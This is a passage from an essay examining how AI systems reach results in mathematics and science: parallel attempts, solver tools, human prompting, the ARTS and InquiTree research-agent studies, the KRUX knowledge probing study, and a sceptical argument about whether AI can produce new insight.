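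OpenAI's earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has similar gaps. Mint reports that the company said its model took 88 hours to find a solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the computing figure is roughly right, it comes to about $170,000 for each of the 88 hours, far more than one chain of thought would cost. The model would then have done a great deal of work in parallel during that time rather than follow a single line of reasoning.

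### What can stand in for depth

Many parallel attempts can replace a deep search if a short route to the solution exists and the model occasionally finds it. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of choosing the right idea at the start, and the rest is easy. With 4,000 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, even if no attempt backtracks. The published proof would be the same if the model had found it by backtracking.

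Tools can also do the searching. Zheng and colleagues describe how their system converted a problem about geometric tilings into a satisfiability problem, which involves deciding whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of conditions. The system then passed it to a standard solver. Such solvers try an assignment and go back when they find a contradiction, often a very large number of times. The system needed mathematical judgement to find the conversion, but it left the backtracking to the solver.

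People shorten the search by choosing what to ask. Yang-Hui He notes that nearly all the prominent results of 2026 came from prompts by serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. A mathematician who asks about a promising special case has already ruled out many unpromising ones. In another project with the AI co-mathematician, Gergely Bérczi supplied background, known methods and directions suggested by his earlier work with AlphaEvolve. The system then produced proofs of two of his conjectures, though the proofs were still under review.

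Some reported AI results involved no search for a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. The mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website had listed the problems as open because he did not know of a solution.

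The models may still search deeply, but these explanations mean that a correct result, even a very difficult one, could have been reached in several ways. ERA's comparison with a thousand separate attempts is more informative than a more famous theorem would be, because it rules out one of these explanations.

### Choosing which experiment to extend

A poor result can come from a bad idea or a bad experiment, so a search that ranks ideas only by their scores can drop a good idea if its first experiment was bad.

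*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machine-learning research that is meant to tell these cases apart. One language model, the "scientist", reads the code and records of earlier experiments, decides which experiment to extend and proposes what to try. Another model writes and runs the code.

In one task, classifying recordings of brain activity, an image-recognition network applied to pictures of the signals reached an error of 0.557. The next two variations were worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. A program using Monte Carlo tree search then switched to a different approach, and its later attempts had errors of 4.08 and 9.43. ARTS found from the training records that the error was still falling when training stopped, and concluded that the networks needed more training. It kept the image-recognition approach and eventually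 reached 0.467.

This is a good example of the judgement that backtracking in science requires, because going back looked right based on the scores, but the records showed it would be a mistake. ARTS also did best on 16 of 22 tasks, and its average score was 15.3% higher than the best competing method's.

However, part of ARTS's improvement may come from adding a stronger model. ARTS used OpenAI's o3 as its scientist and Gemini 3 Flash to write code. Juneja and colleagues ran the competing methods, which normally use one model for both jobs, with Gemini 3 Flash alone. On two hard tasks, o3 was the only scientist model that reliably improved on the starting code.

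In a second version, the scientist was a small model with four billion parameters that kept learning during the search. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing experiments and ideas that led to high scores. On a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is the best human result, its average over 12 tasks rose from 0.72 to 1.01. One task, predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, inflates both averages. The trained system was right 99.8% of the time on that task, against 83% for the best human entry, a lead so large that it may reflect leaked answers or overfitting. Without that task, the published results average about 0.52 before training and 0.77 after it, which is still a gain but no longer supports the claim that the system matches the best human results.

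On a maze task, o3 had identified that the program needed a memory, but it gradually moved away from the idea as its record of experiments grew. The small model returned to the idea and made it work. Its average score of 53.0 was slightly above the best human result of 52.5.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests longer investigations in neuroscience, where results come more slowly and are less certain. The benchmark turns 30 papers into trees of subtopics, studies and results. An agent sees the general topic, proposes a subtopic and a study, receives the result, and decides whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw a conclusion. If a proposal doesn't match anything in the paper, the environment rejects it and gives increasingly specific hints.

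The agents stopped early. GPT-5 visited about 35% of the subtopics at low reasoning effort and 32% at high effort, so more reasoning at each step did not widen the search. None of the other models visited more than 34%. The models date from 2025, and the score measures how much of one known investigation an agent retraces, so it penalises good ideas that the original researchers never pursued.

Cui sometimes replaced a true result with a plausible false one. When he showed models these false results separately and asked whether they were valid, many did little better than chance, at around 50%. During an investigation, the share of false results that led a model to repeat the study could be even lower. Cui sees this as a loss of critical judgement in long tasks, but the two figures measure different things, because the first test forces a choice between valid and invalid, while an agent in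 an investigation continues by default. The agents also repeated studies far less often after true results than after false ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Their main fault was that they rarely repeated a study when a result seemed wrong.

That fault matters for deep search because backtracking begins with noticing that something is wrong. All but one of the models also did worse on papers published after their training data ended. With only 30 papers, this evidence is suggestive at best, but part of what looks like good research judgement could be memory.

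### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Scientific problems may be hard for language models mainly because the models lack the relevant facts or can't recall them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They combined tasks from ten scientific benchmarks into a collection called SciReas and developed KRUX, a method that gives a model useful facts without the answer.

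The facts came from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A language model extracted general statements, such as definitions and mechanisms, and left out anything specific to the question. The researchers found no leaked answers in a manual check of 100 sets. They then added the facts to the questions for two much smaller models. These are the results on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers:

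| Version | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With facts from its own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| After training on long reasoning | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Original model with R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After training, with R1's facts | 54.5% | 54.7% |

For both models, R1's facts helped more than the extra training in reasoning did. This supports the view that knowledge is a major bottleneck. But the two benefits were additive, so knowledge was not the only bottleneck.

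The result also separates knowledge from search less cleanly than it seems to. R1 wrote its facts while solving the same question, so they are facts that a stronger solver had already selected as relevant. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², telling a prover that squares leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3 supplies a fact, but it also lets the prover skip the size comparison and the attempt with k = 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that supplied facts may narrow the search even when they add nothing to the model's knowledge.

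A further experiment supports that explanation. The researchers trained the models only on mathematics and extracted facts from their reasoning on science questions. The original models were about equally accurate on these facts when asked directly. When given these facts, the original Qwen model scored 36.9% on GPQA, compared with 34.2% when given facts from its own reasoning. On another benchmark, it scored 63.7% compared with 59.0%. Training in reasoning had improved the choice of which facts to bring up, which is a form of judgement about where to search.

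SciReas also contains questions on which reasoning seems to be the limit. The researchers collected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly with little reasoning and correctly with more. Human reviewers examined a sample of the wrong answers and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. On these questions, GPT-5's advantage from high reasoning effort grew from 3 percentage points to 12. These are still exam questions, with a few steps and a known answer, so they provide little evidence about the depth of a research project.

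Broad knowledge can shorten a search. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture used methods from another field, and ERA's best program combined two published methods. A model that has read both literatures may find in a few steps a connection that would take a specialist a long search. The claim that expert-level AI needs deep search is therefore weakest for problems whose solutions combine existing ideas.

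### Whether new insights need a different kind of model

A sceptical argument from AI forums holds that language models are limited instead by their inability to discover new insights. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn to play Go well from scratch, but choosing a move afterwards takes very little computation. On this view, discovering the patterns that make a huge space of possibilities manageable takes far more computation than using them. Training gives language models the insights that people have already discovered, and the models apply these when they answer a question, in one step or in many, without discovering new ones. Discovery would need a system that keeps learning while it works, and perhaps a million times more computation than the models of 2025 used.

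The argument's distinction between learning and using what one has learned is correct, but the argument depends on treating the worst case as typical. Even if finding a solution requires exponential search in general, it can be manageable for a particular problem whose structure earlier knowledge helps to reveal.

The results of 2026 show that language models can produce new insights. AI alone solved open problems that had no existing solution to retrieve, and Lean has checked some of the proofs. If recombining known methods did not count as a new insight, much of what mathematicians admire in each other's work would not count either.

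The compute estimate also looks wrong for mathematics. If all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems, solved or not, used the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups of published results. That is a lot of compute for one question, but tiny compared with training a frontier model. The Navier–Stokes claim may have taken far more, and it may be closer to the kind of discovery the argument is about.

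The argument is stronger where the system has to learn from experiments. The small model in ARTS improved when it kept learning during the search, as the argument predicts, and it returned to an idea that o3 had abandoned. But laboratories can't supply the fast, certain feedback that AlphaGo Zero learned from, and most of the impressive results so far come from fields where a computer can check a proof or score a program.

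The argument also applies to deciding what to ask, which is not part of solving open problems. In 2023 Yang-Hui He and others proposed a test for AI discovery that requires a system to produce a conjecture without human steering, state it precisely, and make it interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He writes that no major conjecture by an AI has yet passed. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the questions are so specialised or go against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this.
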